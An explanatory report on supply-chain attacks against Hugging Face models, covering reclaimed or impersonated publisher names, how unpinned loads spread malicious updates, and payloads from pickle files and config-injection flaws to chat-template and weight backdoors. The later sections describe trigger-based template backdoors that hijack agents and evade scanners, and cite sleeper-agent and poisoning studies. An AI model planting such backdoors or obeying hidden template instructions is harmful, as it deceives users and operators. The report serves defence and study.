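Gu and colleagues found 439,887 Hugging Face apps with hyphens in their names, and almost all of them had at least one matching publisher name that nobody had registered. They also counted 5,069 deleted apps in 30 days in the spring of 2025. A search of web page code found 152 sites that embedded apps, but only nine of those sites embedded a deleted app whose address an attacker could claim. The search could not find every embedded app, so the true number of sites at risk is probably higher.

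### Old names on GitHub and PyPI

GitHub has the same basic weakness. According to GitHub's *Renaming an organization*, as soon as an organisation changes its name, the old name becomes available for anyone to register. GitHub redirects old links to the renamed organisation's repositories, but whoever registers the old name can create repositories that override those redirects.

GitHub protects busier repositories by permanently retiring their full addresses. A public repository qualifies if, in the week before the name change, people cloned (copied) it more than 100 times or used it more than 100 times in GitHub Actions, the site's automation service. GitHub also retires the address of any repository containing an action, a reusable step for that service, that its owner has listed on GitHub's marketplace. For public container images, the threshold is 5,000 downloads.

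Someone else can still register the old organisation's name, but cannot recreate a repository at a retired address. The rule doesn't protect a little-used repository, even if a few companies depend on it. For example, a tool that one company's build system downloads once a day would have only seven clones a week.

Actions have an additional safeguard when their owner renames a repository. According to GitHub's *Renaming a repository*, the site does not redirect requests for an action to its new address. Any automated job that uses the old address fails with an error, which prompts developers to correct the address.

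Package names on PyPI do not include a publisher. When the owner of a project deletes it, the name normally becomes available to anyone, including an attacker. PyPI does not accept reused filenames, even from a new owner, so the attacker cannot replace an old release with a different file of the same name. But the attacker can publish a newer release, which anyone who installs the package without specifying a version will receive.

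A similar rule would do less for users of a model hub. Model files often have the same names in every revision, and the usual way of loading a model requests the newest revision. A user who has pinned the model to a commit hash would get an error from the attacker's new repository, because it would not contain that commit.

npm sometimes replaces a malicious package with a placeholder, which prevents anyone else from using the name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of package names that language models invent, found 13 npm names with such placeholders. On PyPI, the study found ten names with records of past malware, but the packages were gone. A user cannot tell from a missing package page whether the name is available. npm's malware placeholders also do not protect a name when an honest owner deletes a harmless package that other people still use.

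### Names the publisher never held

An attacker can also register a company's name before the company does, because Hugging Face lets anyone create an organisation under any unused name. *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, a blog post by a security tester who writes as 5stars217, describes how this can give an outsider control of models that the company's own staff made. The tester created organisations with companies' names and invited employees to join. The invitations looked official because they came from Hugging Face's own email address.

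Some employees found the organisations by themselves and asked to join. The tester let them in and gave them write permission, and some then created repositories there. As administrator, the tester could read and change everything they uploaded. 5stars217 calls this the most effective method they have found for getting people to run a malicious model.

This attack is impersonation, because the company never held the name and the attacker did not steal an account or inherit old references. The result still closely resembles account takeover, since the models are genuine, company employees uploaded them, and an outsider can replace the files at any time. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a copy of a case from MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems), also classifies it as impersonation. If the company had once owned the name and deleted it, the same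 invitations would be part of a namespace reuse attack.

5stars217 recommends checking that the creator of an organisation has an email address at the company's domain. This might have stopped the tester, whereas a rule against reusing deleted names would not have.

Other impersonators do not involve the company's staff. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* reports organisations on Hugging Face that used the names of Visa, SpaceX, Ericsson and other well-known companies. Several hosted models with harmful code. Code in a model under the name of the retailer Alshaya copied the user's environment variables, which often include access keys, and sent them to an outside server. A program that downloads a model cannot check whether the organisation has a verified badge.

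Some names are risky even though no publisher has ever used them. The model-loading function in Hugging Face's `transformers` library accepts either a local folder or an address on the hub. A developer might write `checkpoints/some-model` to mean a local folder, but if someone else runs the code without that folder, the library looks for a publisher called `checkpoints` on Hugging Face.

The security company Checkmarx reported this problem to Hugging Face in October 2025 and describes it in *AI Model Confusion*. Its researchers found the mistake in sample code from a Fortune 500 company and registered the name `checkpoints` to keep attackers from using it. Other users already held similar names, such as `pretrained` and `output`, though Checkmarx found no malicious activity. Developers can avoid the problem by starting the path with `./`, which marks it as a local folder.

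### Does Hugging Face still release old names, and should it?

Hugging Face still let people re-register deleted names in 2025. Saraf and Balassiano did so for their cloud tests and wrote that September that anyone could do the same. Gu and colleagues, whose data run to December 2025, also found that the hub allowed it. Hugging Face has since fixed several of the problems Gu and colleagues reported, but they do not specify which, so the hub may no longer allow this.

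An attacker cannot register every old name. The blocklist that Hugging Face described to Legit Security prevents people from registering some popular ones. Inactive accounts also keep their names, because the company neither deletes the accounts nor transfers their names to other people, according to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Claiming inactive username*. To publish under the name of an inactive account such as Hexgrad's, an attacker would have to take over the account itself.

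GitHub also refuses requests for names that appear inactive. GitLab, another code-hosting site, allows such requests under its *Name Squatting Policy*. The current holder must reply to keep the name, and logging in is not enough. This frees abandoned names, but an owner who has stopped reading email could lose a name that other people's software still uses.

The main argument for releasing names is that people make mistakes and change their plans. In one Hugging Face forum thread, the user MaxwellMeyer said he had renamed his personal account to `PramaLLC`, after his company. The company then wanted to create an organisation with that name, but users and organisations can't share a name, and he had already used the one name change he was allowed. A staff member renamed his account so that the company could use the name. In another thread, *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, a user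 asked Hugging Face to delete a wrongly named organisation and a user account so that they could start again.

If Hugging Face permanently retired every old name, it would have to refuse such requests or make exceptions. An attacker could also block a company from using its own name by registering that name and then deleting the account. But when the hub releases a name that people still rely on, the risk falls on downstream users, who had no part in the publisher's decision and may never hear of it.

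Hugging Face could avoid most of this conflict by retiring the full addresses of models instead of publishers' names, as GitHub does for busy repositories. A new owner of `DentalAI` could then publish other models, but not another `toothfAIry`. This would restrict the new owner very little, and it would have blocked the attacks on Vertex AI and Azure, which both depended on recreating a model at its old address.

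However, a popularity threshold like GitHub's would leave some models unprotected. Hugging Face's mechanism missed a publisher with more than 250,000 downloads, and a model with few downloads may still be in a cloud company's catalogue. Retiring the address of every public model would be safer. There could be an exception for former owners who deleted a model by accident.

Even with this rule, the new owner of a well-known name could publish new models under it and benefit from the old publisher's reputation. Hugging Face would also need to retire the web addresses of deleted apps, because an attacker can obtain one of these addresses under a different publisher's name.

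## How does a malicious update reach the people who use the model?

When an attacker publishes a malicious update under a trusted name, each user's software downloads it the next time it requests the model's current files from the hub. The attacker doesn't need to send users anything, and the hub doesn't push updates to them. How quickly the update spreads depends on how often users' software requests the model, and on whether it requests the current files or a specific commit.

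### One load, step by step

Suppose a program calls `from_pretrained("publisher/model")`, the usual way to load a model with the `transformers` library. The call does not name a revision, so the library uses the latest version on the `main` branch, which is the default according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. It keeps the files in a cache, a folder on the user's own disk whose layout Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes. The load then goes roughly like this:

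1. The library asks the hub about a file on `main`, such as `config.json`. The hub replies with the hash of the newest commit and an identifier computed from the file's contents.
2. If the cache already holds a file with that identifier, the library reuses it. Otherwise it downloads the new file.
3. The library writes the hash of the newest commit into a small text file called `refs/main`. It also creates a folder named after that commit, with links to the files that belong to it.
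4. The program loads the model from that folder.

A user who has already cached the model can still receive the malicious update, because the library checks for a newer commit. The cache also makes the update harder to notice. If the attacker has edited only the chat template, a user with 140 GB of cached weights downloads just a few kilobytes, and the model takes no longer than usual to load.

The download function in an R package for the hub also uses `main` unless the user chooses another revision, according to R Documentation's *hub_download*. Rust, Swift and JavaScript libraries use the same cache layout, as does llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers.

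### When does a machine pick up the change?

A program that is already running keeps the model in memory and does not look for changes. A server that loaded the model in March and has not restarted since is still using the March weights. What happens at the next load depends on how the user has set things up:

| Situation | Does the next load fetch the update? |
|---|---|
| New machine, or a cleared cache | Yes, with all the other files |
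| Build or test job that starts with an empty disk | Yes, on every run |
| Restarted program with a cached copy and a connection to the hub | Yes, but only the changed files |
| Program set to use only cached files | No |
| Model copied into a container image | No, until someone rebuilds the image |
| Load pinned to a commit hash | No |

A program that uses only cached files can still load a malicious update if it shares a machine with other programs. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that the cache is designed as a central store for all the libraries that depend on the hub. If one program fetches the malicious commit, it also updates `refs/main`. A second program that works offline but requests `main` will then load the malicious files from the shared cache.

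Large services start and stop copies of a model all day, so they can pick up a change without anyone deploying it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes this process in KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers. Each copy of the model runs in a pod, a group of containers that share files. Before the model server starts, a helper container called the storage initializer downloads the model from a hub or online storage. The server's disk keeps no copy for the next pod, so every new pod downloads the model again. If only the main container crashes and restarts, the pod reuses its old files without running the helper again.

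During an attack, a service like this could run two versions of a model at once. Older pods would still have the genuine model, while pods started to handle extra traffic would have the attacker's. The service's configuration would look the same throughout. Kubernetes can check a configuration before a pod starts, but the model is downloaded after that check, when the same Hugging Face address may lead to different files.

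Operators can avoid the repeated downloads by packing the model into a container image, which each server stores after its first use. In Kliukovkin's tests, a new copy of a 140 GB model took 11.7 seconds to answer its first request when the image was already on the server, and 40.7 minutes when the model had to be downloaded from online storage. The tests did not download from Hugging Face, but the same helper container handles downloads from both.

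A company that switches to images for speed also stops picking up changes to the model automatically. But if it builds an image during the attack, the image will contain the malicious files, and every server that uses that image will load them.

### Why doesn't reverting the repository fix everything?

Once the publisher regains control, they can restore the old files, normally by adding a new Git commit on top of the malicious one. Programs that request `main` then get the restored files, but the malicious commit remains in the repository's history, and anyone who requests it by its hash can still download it.

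A careful developer who pinned the model during the attack, using the newest hash on the website, would have pinned the malicious version. The revert would not affect that developer's program, which would keep loading the attacker's files until someone changed the hash or the hub removed the commit.

The files also stay on the disks of people who downloaded them. In the forum thread *How to sync to the latest version with `snapshot_download`, old files removed*, a user noticed that obsolete files remained in the cache after an update, and the library's maintainer confirmed this behavior. The old files are usually harmless, because the next online load switches to the restored commit. But a machine that cannot reach the hub, or that uses only cached files, will keep loading the malicious version because its `refs/main` still contains that version's hash.

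Reverting a malicious update doesn't undo what its code has already done. If the code stole a password when the model was loaded, the attacker still has it after the publisher restores the files.

Users may also have trouble finding out whether they received the update. Hugging Face shows an organisation's administrators how much data each member downloaded, but the *Hub documentation* says these figures do not show which repositories, revisions or files the member fetched. The cache on a user's own machine is better evidence, because it has a folder named after the malicious commit if the machine downloaded it, but a build machine that deletes its disk after each job deletes this folder too.

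### How many projects pin a version?

Few projects appear to specify which version of a model they use. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 GitHub projects that relied on models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub for their main functions. Every project had at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of likes, and the code dated from February 2024. Only 47 projects (12%) specified a version for any model.

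Even this figure may overstate how many projects were safe from a malicious update. It includes projects that named a tag or branch, and whoever controls the repository can point either one to a different commit. Nobody appears to have published a count of projects that pin a full commit hash.

*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) scanned 200 open-source systems that use language models and found unpinned models in only 72 of them (36%). The other 64% do not necessarily pin models from Hugging Face, because the scan also covered models that companies run on their own servers. The study's example is `gpt-4o`, a name that OpenAI can switch to a newer version of its model. The researchers also did not estimate how many cases their tool missed.

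An unpinned reference can also last a long time. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 GitHub projects. The projects added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 transitions between releases, about one in seven, and changed their software libraries three times as often. They also tended to add new models without removing old ones, so a project may keep loading a model that its developers rarely think about.

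Some developers would struggle to say which models their software uses. In the study by Yasmin and colleagues, just over half of the 401 projects used more than one model, and 236 named their models only in the source code. Only 85 listed all of them in documentation or a configuration file. A company that hears a publisher's account has been hijacked may have to search its own code, and the code of the tools it uses, to find out whether it relies on that publisher's models.

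### Would an unexplained change to the weights stand out?

Users would probably not notice a malicious update, because legitimate publishers often change models without a clear announcement. Software packages usually have version numbers that rise with each release, but Hugging Face has no official numbering system for models. Some publishers put a number in the model's name, and others replace the files and keep the same name.

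In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) analysed 52,227 language models and found 148 naming practices. Where names included version numbers, major and minor versions did not differ significantly in the kinds of change they contained. The researchers suspect that publishers often choose the numbers arbitrarily.

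The study describes its main figure on unannounced changes, 40.87%, in two different ways. In the abstract, it is the share of changes to weight files that neither the model's name nor its documentation reflected, but in the body of the paper, it is the share of all file changes that affected model files. Either way, publishers change weights often enough that a new weight file is not suspicious by itself, and the study found that version names did not communicate these changes.

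Users often can't check a Hugging Face update against the project's GitHub page, where many publishers keep the code that trained the model, because the two sites are updated at different times. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, a second study by the same group (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025), compared the timing of commits on the two sites for 325 families of models. Changes on GitHub reached Hugging Face after an average of 15.82 days. In the most common pattern, which covered 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites barely overlapped, and one site often became inactive while work continued on the other.

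The Indonesian language model `cahya/bert-base-indonesian-522M` had no activity on Hugging Face for three months in 2020, while its developer made several updates on GitHub. Then a few changes appeared on the hub, including converted weight files. To someone watching only the hub, this would have looked like a takeover of a neglected account.

The second study measured when people made commits but not whether those commits changed the weights, so it doesn't show how often weights appear on the hub without a matching release on GitHub. It does suggest that an alarm based on mismatched dates would go off constantly.

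### Mirrors, derived models and default settings

Some users download models from a cloud company's catalogue or from a mirror, which is a server that keeps its own copies of the hub's models, instead of from the publisher's repository. A mirror that refreshes once a day might miss a six-hour attack. But if it refreshes during the attack, it could keep serving the malicious files for most of a day after the publisher restores the original. A catalogue that fetches the model when a user deploys it has no such delay. In the tests on Vertex AI and Azure, the catalogues deployed whatever was at the model's address at that moment.

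Derived models can carry a malicious update into other publishers' namespaces. Many people fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task) or quantise it (store its weights less precisely to save memory). The 52,227 models in the naming study came from 299 base models, an average of about 175 each.

A derived model inherits the update only if its maker downloaded the original while the malicious files were there. Copies made before the attack are clean, so a takeover of an old model would not affect models already derived from those copies. The risk is greater when a model is new and many people are copying it in the same few days.

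Whether a malicious change passes into a copy of the model depends on where the attacker made it. Fine-tuning normally saves the weights in a new file without any code hidden in the old one, but that code will already have run on the fine-tuner's machine. Altered weights and chat templates can pass into the copy. A derived model can also keep a reference to Python code in the original repository, so a later change to that code may reach the derived model's users too. The original publisher cannot correct or delete a copy in someone else's namespace.

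Other people receive a model because a program they installed uses it by default, and they may never have seen the publisher's name. Researchers took over the account of Kokoro, a speech model, through an expired domain. The companies whose tools support Kokoro therefore matter more to its reach than its page on the hub. If such a tool loads the model from `main`, a change to one repository reaches all the tool's users without a new release.

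### How far did models with known problems spread?

The most detailed evidence on spread concerns models that a security scanner had flagged. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started with 16,977 Hugging Face models from a public database run by the security company Protect AI. The scanner had flagged them for code that could run when the model loads, unsafe operations that run later, or hidden changes to the network's structure.

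The researchers then searched GitHub for each model's exact name and checked whether the projects they found also published software packages. On Hugging Face, they looked for derived models using the tags that link them to their base models, and searched the code of Spaces.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
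| Projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Derived models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models with 22,963 downloads in total |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

The most mentioned model was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software, so some mentions have little to do with real products. The leading model outside this group was a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

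Nguyen and colleagues also examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories to see how programs load the flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included code that checked a model's origin or compared its files with a known hash. They identified 553 places where a program would load a flagged model in a way that matched the model's reported weakness, without the relevant protection. In 48 places, the developer had explicitly allowed remote code.

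These numbers describe models with suspected flaws, not models from hijacked accounts, and a scanner can be wrong. A model's name in a file does not prove that the program loads it. The package figures may also overstate use, because the researchers counted packages from any repository that mentioned a flagged model, and a package may contain only the name. But the search missed private code and any program that assembles the model's name while running.

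The study is still useful for judging takeovers, because thousands of projects mentioned these models despite public warnings about them. A notice posted on a model's page after a takeover would have the same problem, because many of the people who need to read it use the model through someone else's code and have no reason to visit the page.

### How many loads would an attack reach?

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale:

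exposed loads = loads per day × days the update is live × share of loads that are unpinned

Here, a load means one request to the hub for the model by a program. Suppose a hypothetical model gets 10,000 loads a day, 90% of them unpinned. A malicious update that stays up for six hours, or a quarter of a day, would reach 10,000 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 2,250 loads. The table shows how this number changes with the duration, and what it would be if half the loads were pinned.

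| Time live | 90% unpinned | 50% unpinned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 375 | 208 |
| 6 hours | 2,250 | 1,250 |
| 1 day | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 week | 63,000 | 35,000 |
| 30 days | 270,000 | 150,000 |

Early detection protects the model's users as a whole more than wider pinning does. Finding the update within an hour instead of a week cuts the number of exposed loads by a factor of 168, while raising the pinned share from 10% to 50% cuts it by less than half. But a single project can reduce its own exposure to zero by pinning a clean commit, however long the attack lasts.

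The 90% is an assumption. It is close to the 88% of projects that specify no version in the study by Yasmin and colleagues, but that figure is a share of projects rather than loads. One company with thousands of servers could account for most of a model's loads, and whether it specified a version would then matter more than what everyone else did.

The number of exposed loads can also be much higher than the number of exposed machines, because one machine can load the model many times. Suppose the 10,000 daily loads come from 500 machines that each load the model 20 times a day, and 450 of the machines are unpinned. In six hours, each of those 450 machines loads the malicious update five times, which gives the 2,250 loads in the table. After 30 days there are 270,000 exposed loads, but still only 450 exposed machines. If the loads came from build jobs that each ran on a new machine, the number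 of exposed machines would keep growing.

The calculation leaves out later harm from copies. A mirror or container image might fetch the malicious files once and pass them on to thousands of users, and offline machines may keep loading them after the revert.

A model's public download count is a poor estimate of how many people an attack would affect, because of how the hub counts downloads. Kokoro's nearly 13 million downloads a month come to about 430,000 a day. Using that count as the number of loads would put the six-hour figure at almost 100,000.

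According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files, usually `config.json`, as a download. This includes HEAD requests, which ask for a file's details without fetching the file. A program that checks for changes and finds its cached copy up to date can therefore raise the count without downloading anything. The same program would have picked up a malicious update if one had been published, so the count is somewhat useful for measuring how often software checks the hub.

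The rule varies with the type of model. For models in GGUF, a format that packs everything into one file, the hub counts every such file, so a person who copies a repository with several versions adds several downloads. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* explains that, for datasets, the hub counts all the files that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download. The published rules for models describe no such grouping.

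The download count can also be too low. A download by a mirror counts once, however many users the mirror serves. A program that has pinned a commit can load its files from the cache without contacting the hub, so the count probably underrepresents pinned loads. The all-time total can also fall from one day to the next. Users discussed such drops in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, and one reply recommended treating them as corrections.

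A publisher must pay to get a closer estimate of the number of affected users. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the ordinary figures include repeat downloads by the same user. The company offers a log of individual requests, with a scrambled identifier for each user or internet address, as an extra for its most expensive plan. The log's listed fields include the time and repository of each request but not the revision, so after an attack the publisher would have to work out from the times which requests might have received the malicious files.

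## What can a malicious update contain, and would scanning catch it?

A malicious update can attack the user's computer or alter the model's answers. An attack on the computer has to run code there, through a weight file, a Python script or a flaw in the software that loads the model. Altering the answers only requires changing the model or the text it receives, and the user's software still works as its developers intended.

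Safetensors, the weight format that holds only numbers and their description, closes one of these routes:

| What the attacker changes | What the attack needs on the user's side | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights saved as a pickle file | Software that opens pickle files without effective restrictions | Yes, if the software refuses other formats |
| Python code in the repository | Permission for remote code | No |
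| Settings that exploit a flaw in a loading library | A vulnerable version of the library | No |
| Chat template | Software that uses the template supplied with the model | No |
| The numbers in the weights | Nothing beyond using the model | No |

### Weight files that run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. An instruction can tell Python to import a function by name and call it. Legitimate files use this to rebuild arrays of numbers, but a malicious file can name a function that runs system commands, and Python will call it while loading the model.

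PyTorch's restricted loading mode, now the default, permits only functions on a fixed list. Some legitimate models need other functions. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites a test in which the mode rejected 219 of 1,496 Hugging Face models for this reason. Models from some well-known providers, such as FastAI and Ultralytics, load only with the mode turned off. If an attacker took over such a provider's account, many of its users would already have disabled the protection.

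The restricted mode has also had a serious flaw. CVE-2025-32434, disclosed in April 2025, let a specially made file run code even with the mode turned on.

Safetensors avoids the problem because the format has no instructions to execute. The file begins with a description of each array (its name, number type, shape and position), followed by the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. But an attacker with write access can replace the safetensors file with a pickle file, and software that accepts both formats may load it without warning.

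### Python code in the repository

Remote code is simpler for an attacker to use than a pickle file, because the attacker doesn't have to hide code inside another format. The attacker edits a Python file that the library already imports, and anyone who has permitted remote code runs the new version the next time they load the model.

Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories that contain custom loading code on five hubs. They then used Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns, to look for weaknesses:

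| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Share of all repositories | Share of those that Bandit flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 1.74% | 7.70% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 3.20% | 31.92% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 4.65% | 6.73% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | 46.15% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | 75.00% |

These add up to 46,097 repositories, which the study rounds to about 45,000. Although only a small share of Hugging Face models use custom code, it is most common in models with new designs, and 64.4% of the hub's custom-code models generate text. A user who follows the latest language models will therefore see the permission request far more often than one time in fifty.

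Many Python files in a repository never run during loading, so the researchers traced which ones could and kept 67,009 of 128,487. Most of the problems in these files were minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which are routine error checks that can make a program fragile. Almost all of the warnings from another tool, CodeQL, were about comparisons whose timing might reveal a secret. Semgrep found more serious problems in 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories, mainly unsafe loading of pickle files and the use of `eval`, which runs text as code.

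Siddiq and colleagues also used the tool YARA to search for signatures of known malware. It matched 6.98% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches were to the signature of a 3D graphics format, and most of the others related to virtual machines. They do not treat any of this as clear evidence of malware.

That is reassuring about the code at the time, but an attacker's edit could still be hard to spot because legitimate model code also downloads files, opens pickles and starts other programs. Bandit alone flagged 3,803 places where code in Hugging Face repositories unsafely downloads something else from the hub, so taking over one repository may be enough to affect models in others.

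Some developers also misunderstand what `trust_remote_code=True` permits. In the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read, some believed that it only lets the library load descriptive data about the model. Others confused it with pinning and thought that choosing a revision also switched the permission on or off.

### Flaws in the loading libraries

A user who refuses remote code and loads only safetensors files can still be at risk if the loading library has a flaw. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the best-documented recent case, CVE-2026-4372.

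The flaw was in how `transformers` read `config.json`, a model's settings file. The library copied almost every entry in the file into its internal settings, including one that selects a kernel, which is optional code that speeds up part of the calculation. If that entry contained the address of a repository on the hub, the library downloaded the Python package there and ran it without checking whether the user had permitted remote code. The attack did not use the weight file, so that file's format made no difference.

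The attack worked only on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package installed. Pluto Security gives the vulnerable versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, because earlier ones lacked the step that downloads the kernel. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Both sources give 5.3.0 as the fixed version. Hugging Face released it on 4 March 2026, within ten days of Pluto Security's report. The library now ignores the dangerous entry and requires permission for remote code before loading a kernel from outside Hugging Face's official kernel organisation.

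Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix. The number of exposed machines was certainly far smaller, because the `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% of that figure, and repeat downloads inflate both counts. Pluto Security replies that the machines with `kernels` installed are the valuable ones, since they tend to run models on expensive hardware and hold cloud credentials. That is plausible, and it would make each break-in more harmful, but it doesn't change how many there could have been.

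Many users were slow to install the fix. They had little reason to hurry until the public record appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the release, because the release notes mentioned a security problem in a single line among other kernel changes. Almost three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs.

Other flaws followed:

- In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) recorded that a repository's own settings could override the user's refusal of remote code in `transformers` 5.2.0. This affected the loading of one type of model, LightGlue.
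- In July, Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in `diffusers`, another Hugging Face library, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.
- A milder flaw came to light in September. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's Python file to disk before asking for permission. They still did not run it without permission.

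A flaw like CVE-2026-4372 is valuable to an attacker with a stolen account because it lets them target careful users too. The attacker could add one line to the settings of a popular model that has never needed custom code and change nothing else.

### Chat templates and settings

The chat template, which turns a conversation into the model's input text, runs every time someone sends a message. An attacker who edits it can alter that text without changing the weights.

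Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define the attack in terms of a trigger phrase and a hidden instruction. If T is the original template, m the conversation and T′ the altered template, then:

- T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase;
- T′(m) = T(m), in every other case.

The template puts the hidden instruction before any instructions from the company that runs the model, in the position models are trained to obey most readily. Filters that check users' messages for attacks miss it because the user never typed it. The user only has to run the model with the template that came with it, so a developer who supplies their own template is safe from this attack.

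The researchers tested 18 models from seven families. When the trigger appeared, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, the altered templates made models include a web address the attacker chose more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change. The attack also worked on AI agents, programs in which a model uses tools such as a browser. In 3,868 test runs, it got past every defence in the two agent benchmarks.

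These results depend on which trigger the attacker picks. A rare phrase will affect few people, but a common one gives users more chances to notice that something is wrong.

Safetensors offers no protection here, because the template is stored in a text file separate from the weights. A GGUF model stores everything in one file, including its template. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* examined GGUF models in January 2026 and found that nearly all of them had a template.

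Templates can also run code if the software that processes them has a flaw, such as CVE-2024-34359 in a popular Python package for GGUF models. Developers can prevent this by running templates in a sandbox, which restricts what the templates can do. A sandbox doesn't stop the attack that Fogel and colleagues studied, because that attack works by inserting text, which templates are meant to do.

An unusual template is fairly easy to single out, because most repositories reuse a template that many others have. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories. Alterations are harder to spot by reading each template, since the altered ones gained fewer than ten lines and a template can have hundreds. *Canary*, an automated audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, found 24 templates that it classed as malicious. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face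 Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November 2026 scan of every public model on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF repositories. The first count is of templates and the second is of repositories, and the two may define "malicious" differently, but both suggest that such templates exist and are rare.

Other small files can change a model's output too. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies wrapper scripts, which prepare the input and tidy the output, and the settings files they read. The researchers built an attack in which the script alters the model's answer only if the script and the settings match in a particular way, so inspecting either file alone reveals little. This attack needs a secret key on the machine where the model runs, which someone who has only stolen a publisher's account could not normally put there.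 The researchers' simpler versions need no key but are easy to detect.

### Backdoors in the weights

Altered weights are the hardest change to recognise, because the original and malicious files are both very long lists of numbers. Safetensors guarantees that the numbers cannot run as code, but it does not detect whether someone has altered them.

The best-known early demonstration is PoisonGPT, from 2023. The French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. On a standard test, the edited model scored within about 0.1 percentage points of the original. The company impersonated the original publisher by uploading the model under a misspelt version of its name. An attacker with a stolen account could have uploaded the same file under the correct name.

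Later work suggests that a backdoor needs few examples. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant one in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the numbers in the weights). The number needed hardly varied with model size. This simple backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and a subtler behaviour might take more documents.

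That experiment concerned an outsider who slips documents into someone else's training data. Someone who has taken over a publisher's account has an easier job because they can download the finished model, train it further on their own examples and upload the result. This can take very little computing power, as in the Kokoro demonstration, although that speech model is tiny compared with a large language model.

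Backdoor detection is improving but remains limited. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner needs access to the weights, which anyone who downloads the model from a hub has. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same output. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is harder to find this way, because the code is different each time.

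Users also cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor. In Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, backdoored models kept their hidden behaviour through standard safety training.

### What do the hubs' scanners inspect?

Of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied, only Hugging Face documented comprehensive automatic scanning as of October 2025. Each upload triggers several tools:

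- ClamAV compares files with known malware.
- PickleScan lists the functions that a pickle file would import and flags dangerous ones.
- TruffleHog looks for passwords and tokens that the publisher has left in the files.
- Commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog look for harmful code in model files.

Pradhan and colleagues add VirusTotal, which checks a file with dozens of antivirus programs. The hub shows the results as a label beside each file.

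The other hubs do much less. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution by hand, which is manageable with 16 repositories. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented scanning on ModelScope, OpenCSG or PyTorch Hub. Pradhan and colleagues report that OpenCSG does have a scanner, but that it did not scan the test models they uploaded. None of the five hubs provides comprehensive sandboxing for custom code.

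Even on Hugging Face, scanning tools focus on weight files. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar scanners on their collection, and none reported anything in the Python code that could run during loading. This is weak evidence that the code was safe, because these scanners mostly inspect model files. In November 2026, JFrog found a credential-stealing model that consisted of Python code with no weights, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had shown no warning for it.

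Chat templates largely escape inspection too. The altered templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded to Hugging Face passed all the automated scans. They contained no malware, dangerous imports or leaked passwords for the scans to detect. To recognise them as harmful, a scanner would have to predict what the added sentences would make a model do.

### How much do the scanners catch?

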